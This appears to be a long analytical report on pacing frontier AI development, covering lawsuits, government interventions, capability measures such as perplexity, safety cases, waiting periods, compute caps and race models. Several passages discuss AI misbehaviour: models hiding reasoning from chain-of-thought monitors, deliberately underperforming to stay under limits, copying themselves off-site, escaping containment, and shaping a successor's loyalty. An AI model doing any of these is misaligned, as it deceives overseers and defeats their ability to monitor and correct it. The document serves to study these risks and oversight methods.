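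Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislators. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking an order to freeze development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits argue that practices such as recursive self-improvement and developing AGI violate California's Unfair Competition Law, and they cite the executives' own warnings as evidence. No court had ruled as of 13 November. If the nonprofits won, a single judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what would end the freeze, with far less technical help than a regulator would have.

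These proposals are far apart. Suppose a company finishes a model that can do a month of AI research unaided. Under Amodei's law, outsiders would test it, staff would wait two or three months before using it to improve its successor, and the government might order them to stop using it at all. The AI Futures Project's pause would have prevented the company from training the model, because its computers would have been busy serving customers. The Sanders and Casar bill could make possessing the model a crime.

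### Governments have already overridden developers' plans

The US government has changed how companies release their models without any of these laws. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers could not use them again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

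Anthropic had planned a careful staged release, but the government could still take its most advanced models away for nineteen days. A developer that promises hospitals or software companies early access to AGI may therefore be unable to keep that promise. It could at least say beforehand how it would respond to such an order and whether it would tell the public.

A promise to hold a model back has been safer so far because these interventions all restricted access, but that could change. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a government with that view might press a cautious developer to go faster.

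The government has also been less open about its rules than it could reasonably ask a company to be. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't read and challenge the framework as they can OpenAI's definition of a Critical model.

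### What could go wrong if governments decide

Governments are slow. Amodei himself warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to conclude that Astra might be Critical. An agency that had to hold hearings, publish its reasons and allow appeals would need much longer, and its rules could be out of date by the time they took effect. The Commerce Department acted quickly in June, but without such a process. Hearings, published reasons and appeals protect companies from arbitrary decisions, so a regulator can't easily speed up without becoming less fair.

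Officials may also know less than the companies they supervise, and they may use their powers to reward friends or punish critics. The rules that would fit the danger best are also the easiest to abuse in this way, because they require judgement. The AI Futures Project observes that a hostile government could use a risk assessment to single out one company, whereas a limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company.

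Giving governments this power could also create a new danger. Amodei describes AI surveillance that could work out intimate details of every citizen's life, and drone armies that would obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. A government that could block every private AGI while keeping one for itself would be more powerful than any company. This is plausible, since a 2025 US Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would have had officials study options "including potential nationalization". Altman's argument that nobody should have the "ring of power" applies to presidents as much as to chief executives.

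The argument about people who have no say can also support faster deployment. If AGI would produce a cure for a disease, some patients would die during a two-year pause they never consented to. Most of the world's people also can't vote in American elections, so a US law would give them no more say than a decision by OpenAI would. A treaty would represent more of them, though many only through governments they did not choose.

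People who want governments to decide can accept much of this. Lifland defends government power on the grounds that a flawed regulator may still be better than a company judging its own product. That argument is persuasive for the power to stop a dangerous model, but less so for the power to choose who gets a safe one, because a government has its own interests in that choice, including military ones.

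Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think governments should mostly work on reforming institutions instead. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They favour institutional reform because they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do, and because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

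Anthropic's experience with Mythos partly supports them. The model found software flaws faster than people could repair them, so having more people doing repairs would have made everyone safer, whichever company released the next such model. A law that delayed the model would have given those people more time but would not have increased their number.

Resilience is less useful against a permanent loss of control. People who think such a loss is likely will want limits on capability as well. To apply those limits, officials would have to recognise when a model should not be made more capable, and they would be relying on much the same tests as the developers.

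## Whether developers can know beforehand when to hold back

Whether a company or a government enforces a rule for holding models back, somebody has to recognise when the rule applies. They need to know how capable a model is, how dangerous that capability makes it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. They also need some idea of how they would use the extra time. In late 2026 developers can measure capability fairly well. They can test for some dangers and check some safeguards, but people still have to judge whether the results are acceptable, and nobody has measured how much an extra year would improve safety.

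*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to steer or slow AI development, from "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous it is. An advance commitment can provide only capability restraint, so a company with the discipline to stop at once could still go too far if it misjudged how dangerous its model had become.

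### How capable the model is

Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. If a company promised in 2026 to pause at a certain benchmark score, that score might mean very little by 2028. Because benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. On that index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

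OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. If a model predicting three words in a row gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. A model choosing blindly among four equally likely words each time would also get 1/64 (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4), so the perplexity is 4. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which would be about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the last.

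overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the log-perplexities that OpenAI disclosed in November. The last column below converts them into a number of equally likely choices, as in the example.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
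| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in AI are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, a limit on prediction would restrain every ability that grows out of it, including those nobody has thought to test. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Perplexity also improves when researchers find more efficient ways to train, and a limit on the size of training runs would miss those gains. For that reason, someone at METR who posts as Tenobrus thought it much better than counting computing power, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on Mowshowitz's blog,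 Don't Worry About the Vase.

But developers can't yet compare their scores. Models split text into small pieces before predicting it, and two models that split it differently will get different scores on the same page. Scores also depend on which text is used. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). This is sensible for OpenAI because a model is less likely to have seen unpublished code in training, but rivals can't run the same test. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December using different data and different units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Developers would need a common test before they could set a shared limit. An outside body could, for example, keep a secret text and score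 every model's predictions per character, so that differences in how models split text wouldn't affect the comparison.

A larger problem, which Kaplan raised, is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the difference equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Don't Worry About the Vase makes the same point over a longer period, noting that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to train any model with noticeably better perplexity than GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to give up GPT-4.5, a larger model, but could have made most of its other progress up to late 2025.

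A limit on pretraining could also change what developers do, and Lorica reports two of Anthropic's worries about this. Developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. The next model after the limit was lifted might then be a bigger jump than the one the limit had delayed. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a complete system for pacing would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss.

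The obvious remedy is to use several measures together. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors track an index such as Epoch AI's, ideally with some private benchmarks that developers can't train for, and test unreleased models too. Developers might deliberately make a model underperform to stay under a limit, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

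### How dangerous that capability makes it

Even with a perfect capability score, a developer wouldn't know what the model could do to people. OpenAI expects important new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.70, but when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, saw OpenAI's graph, he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. As log-perplexity fell from 0.91 to 0.76, models went from passing exams to making mathematical discoveries. A company that promised to stop at 0.70 wouldn't know whether the dangerous ability appears at 0.72 or 0.65.

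Developers can test for particular dangers directly, as OpenAI did when it had Astra attack hardened software. Such tests show what a model can do when asked, but they are less informative about what it will do unasked, and the Hugging Face accident happened because a model did something nobody had asked for. A developer needs to know both, and a model's tendencies are harder to measure than its capabilities because it may behave differently in a test.

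The first limit that Altman and Brockman propose would depend on monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If an agent writes that it is going to cheat, a second model reading the chain of thought can flag it.

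Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's researchers studied two signs that this might stop working: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. They found that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning, and wants every frontier developer to publish how the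 two are related in its own models.

Perplexity may track one danger better than it tracks overall ability. It misses much of what a model learns in reinforcement learning, but it does seem to indicate how much a model can work out where nobody can read its reasoning. That is a good reason to include it in a commitment. But limiting perplexity alone is worrying, because a developer that responded with more reinforcement learning might end up with a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows.

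To test a monitor, testers could collect runs in which they know a model misbehaved, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many of the misbehaving runs the monitor catches. Suppose it catches 95%. If a company's agents do ten million runs a day and seriously misbehave in one of every ten thousand, the monitor will miss 50 incidents a day. The testers can measure the 95%, but somebody still has to decide whether 50 missed incidents a day are tolerable. That depends on whether the agents are deleting a file or copying themselves to another company's computers. The 95% also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers knew how to recognise.

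Monitorability has an advantage as a trigger because it gets worse as models improve, so a limit based on it is likely to apply at some point. But a company that wants to continue would then have a strong incentive to announce that another way of monitoring has replaced the chain of thought. The claim might be true, and judges would have to decide how good the new method was, probably with much less experience of it than of the old one.

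### Whether the safeguards are good enough

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies can answer this question with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. An AI developer might want to show that a model can't do serious harm outside the company during training. It could argue that the model has no way to reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it found one, and that staff could then shut it down in time. Each claim needs its own evidence: attempts by experts to break the containment, the monitor's record in tests, and timed shutdown drills. The developer also has to show that the safeguards wouldn't all fail together, which is harder because a model that can get past the containment may also be able to fool the monitor.

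In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for documenting the safety of frontier training runs. They cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI says the documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, and it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because, it says, each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity. Engineers can bend an aircraft wing until it breaks and know that the next wing will obey the same physics, but AI developers have less reason to assume that what they learned about one model will hold for the next.

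A company could meet a commitment to produce structured safety documentation by carefully documenting that it doesn't know whether its safeguards will work. Unless the commitment also sets a standard for what the documentation must conclude, the company can comply without showing that its system is safe.

The AI Futures Project thinks developers should not rely on safety cases to set the pace of development for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if it can't convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control. One of his objections is that the company could stop too late. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is unwise even for a driver who knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more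 slowly than expected. The system also covers only part of the danger, since thieves could steal a company's research methods and use them to build something harmful, even if the company never built a dangerous model itself.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to judge complicated arguments without a principled basis, while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

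OpenAI's own description of safety cases as an aspiration supports much of this. Companies also dislike acting on unclear evidence. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes that point about promises to pause if rivals do. It applies equally to a promise that depends on a disputed safety case. If two good auditors disagree about whether a monitor is adequate, executives with a finished model will find it easy to believe the more optimistic one.

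In August the AI Futures Project wrote that safety cases would be better than a fixed limit on research if somebody could carry them out well. They would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, whereas most of the delay from a fixed limit would come earlier, when models are weaker. They would also reward specific precautions. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to that model, slowing all research by half would help a little, but the company would need to stop using the model until it had a remedy, and it would have to do so to keep its safety case. But the group worries about relying so heavily on judgements that nobody yet knows how to make. It notes, for example, that METR's existing risk report on AI companies gives no numerical estimates, which regulators would need if the law set a maximum level of risk.

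This is a persuasive argument against using safety cases as the only check on deployment. It is a weaker argument against requiring them alongside another check, because a company that has to write down why it believes its containment will work may discover that it has no good reason to believe it.

### Rules that need no verdict on danger

A waiting period forbids a company from using a new model to improve later ones until a fixed time has passed. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make models more capable. An auditor can enforce either rule by checking dates or how the company uses its computers, without having to decide whether a model is dangerous.

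The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods partly because they delay a model's first chance to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims, which gives people time to discover that something is wrong with the model. Waiting periods should also appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up research very much. If they are right, a company loses little by not using its newest model for research. If they are wrong, the rule slows progress most when progress would have been fastest.

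Lifland used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effects of three such measures. One milestone is the full automation of AI research by systems that match the best human researchers. A later one is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
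| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Other research and development continues | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

The effect of a wait grows because the wait applies again to each new model. If every model helps build the next, a company that starts using each model two weeks late falls a little further behind its original schedule every time.

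The six-week delay happens only once, and most of the company keeps working through it. Suppose the training run would have taken 20 weeks, but during the delay researchers use existing models to run smaller experiments and find improvements that shorten the run to 15. The new model then arrives one week late instead of six. Existing models also keep speeding up research during the delay. Anthropic chose both the six-week delay and the 14-day wait for itself, and by these estimates the 14-day wait would slow dangerous capabilities much more if Anthropic kept using it. Lifland thinks the estimates slightly understate the effect of the six-week delay, but even several times the estimated effect would be only a week or two. He is measuring only the delay to capabilities, though. Six weeks could be worth far more if Anthropic used them to fix a security weakness it would otherwise have left open.

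These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they come from a model built by people who expect AI to greatly speed up AI research. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Lifland also calls his assumption about the longer wait generous. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its model in many small steps could argue that the wait never applied. Defining "significantly greater" would also raise the difficulties of measuring capability again.

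Limiting the share of computing power used to make models more capable could give developers more time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift computing power away from capability research. In one example, the share for capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for safety and other non-capability research rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want people to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

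A cap requires a definition of capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. No company could get around it, but it would leave no computing power for safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow some exceptions, and would rather count harmless work as capability research by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They mostly ignore activities that use little computing power. This is reasonable for training runs, but less so if models start finding important improvements by thinking and running a few small experiments. OpenAI expects there could be an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news. A company might then make rapid progress with 15% of its computers.

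Even these rules depend on a judgement about danger, because somebody has to choose the numbers and the starting date. A 60-day wait makes sense only if AI is dangerous enough to justify it but not so dangerous that it calls for 600 days. The advantage is that people make this judgement once, for the whole industry, before any company has a particular model it wants to use.

In August, the members of the AI Futures Project agreed that strict limits should begin around the time when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Their median forecasts for that ranged from 2027 to 2030. But even they disagreed about starting immediately. Some thought it would clearly be good, and others thought it would make little difference or be only slightly good. They also warned against waiting for the milestone, because by the time everyone agreed that AI had reached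 it, AI might already have passed more dangerous ones. They all wanted companies and the government to try out moderate limits immediately, so that both would know how to apply strict ones later.

### What the time would be for

Amodei would use the extra time from slowing down mainly for alignment research. He thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI.

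Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers can learn more now, but much of the useful work in 2023 didn't need a powerful model. Companies could have improved their protection against theft, governments could have trained inspectors, and OpenAI could have drafted the security controls that it had to work out in 25 days when Astra arrived. "Little sense" is therefore too strong a description of slowing down in 2023, which would have done less for alignment research but would have helped with nearly all the other preparation.

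A company could also use his argument to put off slowing down indefinitely. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, so the company could always say that next year would be a better time. Amodei's reason for thinking the best time is now is that models may soon be capable enough to do critical damage. OpenAI's findings on monitoring provide another reason, since researchers can still learn a lot by reading how current models reason and may not be able to do that with later ones. However, the AI Futures Project had argued in August that more capable models could do some of the safety research themselves, which would make a month of delay later on more useful than a month now. That is true only if people can trust the models' work.

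How much a year or two would improve safety is the least certain part, and Amodei is much more hopeful about it than Lifland. No experiment could settle this, but an economic model shows what the answer depends on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and assumes that safety research produces knowledge that makes later AI models less dangerous. In the model, if developing AI at full speed would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

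In that scenario, the company becomes safer by doing more safety research, and capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did better by no more than one percentage point. So a company that promises a delay without specifying what work it will do in the meantime may be promising the less valuable part. These results depend on Gan's assumption about how quickly safety research pays off. If solving the important problems depends more on years of thought than on computing power, extra computing power will help less than Gan's model suggests, and extra time will help more.

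Gan also compared fixing the share for safety research in advance with waiting to learn how productive that research would be. Among the simple rules he tested, committing early did only slightly worse than waiting, unless safety research also made models more capable. This suggests that a company could choose a share now without understanding the future very well. But safety research may often make models more capable. A better method for making a model follow instructions, for instance, also makes a better product.

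A slowdown could also leave people worse off if they waste it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, and complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. A company could address part of this by promising to finish particular work before it continues. For example, it could promise not to train its next model until an outside team has spent a month trying to get misbehaviour past its monitors and has succeeded less often than a rate published beforehand. The company would still have to guess at the right rate, but outsiders could check whether it had used the time as promised. By contrast, a promise to wait six weeks would expire even if the monitors had not improved.

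## How competition weakens a promise made alone

A developer could break even a perfectly worded promise about its monitors. Suppose it promises in January not to deploy its AGI until an outside team can no longer get misbehaviour past the monitors. By October the team is still succeeding, a rival has released a better product, and the developer is losing customers and sales every month it waits.

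Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is worth making today but not worth carrying out when the time comes. In an invented example, a company's promise is immediately worth $2 billion because it attracts researchers and reassures customers and regulators. There is a 30% chance that the company will have to hold back a model, which would cost it $5 billion in sales. The expected cost is $1.5 billion, so the promise is worth making. But if the company does have to hold back a model, it already has its $2 billion. Waiting would cost it $5 billion and breaking its word would cost $3 billion, so it breaks its word. Researchers and regulators who expected this would not have given the company much credit for the promise.

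A company can make a promise sincerely in January and drop it under competitive pressure by October, without having learned anything new about the danger. It might also drop a promise because the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. Outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart, since the company will probably give the same explanation in both.

Competitors make the problem worse by raising the cost of waiting. A company without competitors would mostly make the same sales a few months later, but one with competitors may lose those sales for good.

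### How much safety a leader gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of race. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

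A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, its payoff is 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 if the team doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the follower can win only by choosing a level below 0.1, which gives it an expected payoff of just under 0.1. If the follower lets the leader win, it has a 20% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.1, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader chose a level above 0.2, the follower would do better by undercutting it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example it is 0.2, so the chance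 of disaster is 80%.

Neither team in Armstrong and colleagues' paper can make a binding promise, so the following extension is an illustration, not one of the paper's results. Suppose the leader binds itself to full safety before the follower chooses, and the follower believes it. The leader is then so slow that the follower can win with any safety level below 0.9. Going much lower would only add risk, so the follower chooses a level just under 0.9 and wins, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10%. The leader loses the race, but its payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, because it has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

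The leader is better off losing a fairly safe race than winning a very dangerous one, as long as it places enough value on the follower's success. If enmity is 1, it places no value on that success. Its promise would still prevent most disasters, but its own payoff would fall from 0.1 to 0. With a lead of 0.1, the promise is worthwhile for the leader only if enmity is below about 0.87.

Enmity in this sense doesn't require hatred. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which implies much higher enmity towards a Chinese project than towards Google. By this logic, Anthropic might benefit from binding itself if Google were its only close rival, but not if a Chinese company were just behind.

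The leader's promise is also time-inconsistent. Once the follower has settled on a safety of just under 0.9, the leader can win by cutting its own safety slightly, say from 1 to 0.99, which raises its payoff from 0.45 to 0.99. The follower can work this out too, so it won't believe the promise unless the leader would lose a lot by breaking it. Otherwise, the two teams will be back in the original race.

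If there is a third team, the leader's promise could do harm even if everyone believes it. Suppose the third team is 0.05 behind the second. When the leader commits to full safety, it drops out of contention and leaves the other two to race each other. Because the second team's lead is so small, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and a disaster becomes more likely than if the leader had promised nothing.

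| Illustration, with the leader ahead by 0.1 | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, no promise | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, leader binds itself | Just under 0.9 | About 10% | About 0.45 |
| Two teams, enmity 1, no promise | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Two teams, enmity 1, leader binds itself | Just under 0.9 | About 10% | 0 |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5, leader binds itself | 0.1 | 90% | 0.05 |

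The follower may also misjudge its own precautions. If the follower in the second row thought its safety was 0.9 when it was really 0.4, the chance of disaster would be 60%. The leader's payoff would be 0.2, so the leader would have gained nothing by promising.

The paper's results also suggest that more competitors make a race more dangerous, at least when teams know each other's capabilities. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, its formulas give a 73% chance of disaster with two teams and 87% with five, because the gap between first and second place tends to be smaller in a larger field. Surprisingly, the chance is only 60% for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to take risks.

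All these figures hold only if the race has one finish line and one winner, and every precaution slows a team down. A precaution that also improves the product would be much easier to promise.

### Races that last for months

Developers can change speed during a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. In the main scenario, each lab spends half its computing power on improving capabilities. The labs go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint profits, the same progress would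 take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from a rule that bound all three labs. One lab's restraint would greatly benefit the world, but by Gan's formula, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. It would always have a reason to speed up again, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold.

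Gan also calculates how much safety a lab would demand for one more month of delay. A racing lab would accept the delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. However, Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research, so the result isn't independent evidence of how much real companies care about being first. He also took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example. If that chance is 25%, a racing lab demands about 7 times as much safety as under the common rule, instead of 33 times.

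Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give more reason to hope that a company might hold back alone. They model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

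In one example with moderate danger, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so it loses little by finding out whether the rival will slow down too. Different assumptions about profits and danger would change the size of that loss.

This suggests that a company's lone promise is most believable when the company fears a disaster, because keeping the promise would then protect its own future profits. But its rivals may be less afraid, and a rival that thinks the danger is low will race. Companies in the model also count only the profits they would lose in a disaster and ignore the harm to everyone else.

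Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its best models for a while can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can hold each other to a slow pace only if new models become visible quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a rival that has sped up. Because AI companies compete repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose what they have.

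### What would make restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that drug companies have reason to do safety work even when they are in a hurry, because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on other people.

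"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make a competing company more likely to act responsibly: it trusts its rivals to do the same, it would gain a lot if everyone did, it would lose little if it were the only one, it would gain little by cheating, and it expects a bad outcome if everybody cheats. Close competition makes cheating more rewarding. Disagreement about risk also makes responsible behavior less likely, because cautious companies expect less cautious ones to see little wrong with racing.

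The points used earlier for two companies show how these factors interact. Suppose each company assigns 3 points to both slowing down, 2 to racing while the other slows, 1 to both racing and 0 to slowing down alone. A company should then slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If slowing down alone were worth half a point, a probability of just over a third would be enough. The company would still be taking a risk, but it wouldn't need to trust its rival as much. A government could make slowing down alone worth more by, for example, buying more from companies that hold back dangerous models.

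Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming that the first company to enter a market wins everything. Later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and in many industries they have done better than the leader. The race may also never end, in which case a company that falls behind can catch up. A developer that believed this would find a promise to wait much easier to keep.

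### What people do in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. If companies behave the same way, a developer in second or third place is the most likely to abandon its promises, even if its leaders are as cautious as anyone else's.

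In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, two playing the United States and China and two playing technology companies. In each turn, a team chose how to spend its research effort and took up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. Teams could keep their choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. Play continued until one or more teams built an AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

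In the games, technology companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. Players running companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually cheated.

In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams an explicit choice to delay the most advanced AI for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players came from backgrounds where people worry about AI risk. In some games, players paused before they reached that level, and this often led to better outcomes. Players could therefore hold back earlier in development but not once they had the most advanced AI, as time inconsistency would lead one to expect.

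The games exaggerate the temptation in at least one way. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, so a team that waited might never have got another chance, whereas a real company that delays a model can still release it the next month. The evidence is also impressionistic. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were in Britain or the United States and knew a good deal about AI. The games can help show how a promise might fail, but not how often real companies would break one.

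### The pressures on developers in 2026

Real companies have much more money at stake than the players did. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic's reported revenue for July was equivalent to about $65 billion a year. At that rate, it would need almost eight years to take in $517 billion, so it has to keep growing quickly. The paper argues that the money invested in AI "bets on speed" and will keep companies from slowing down.

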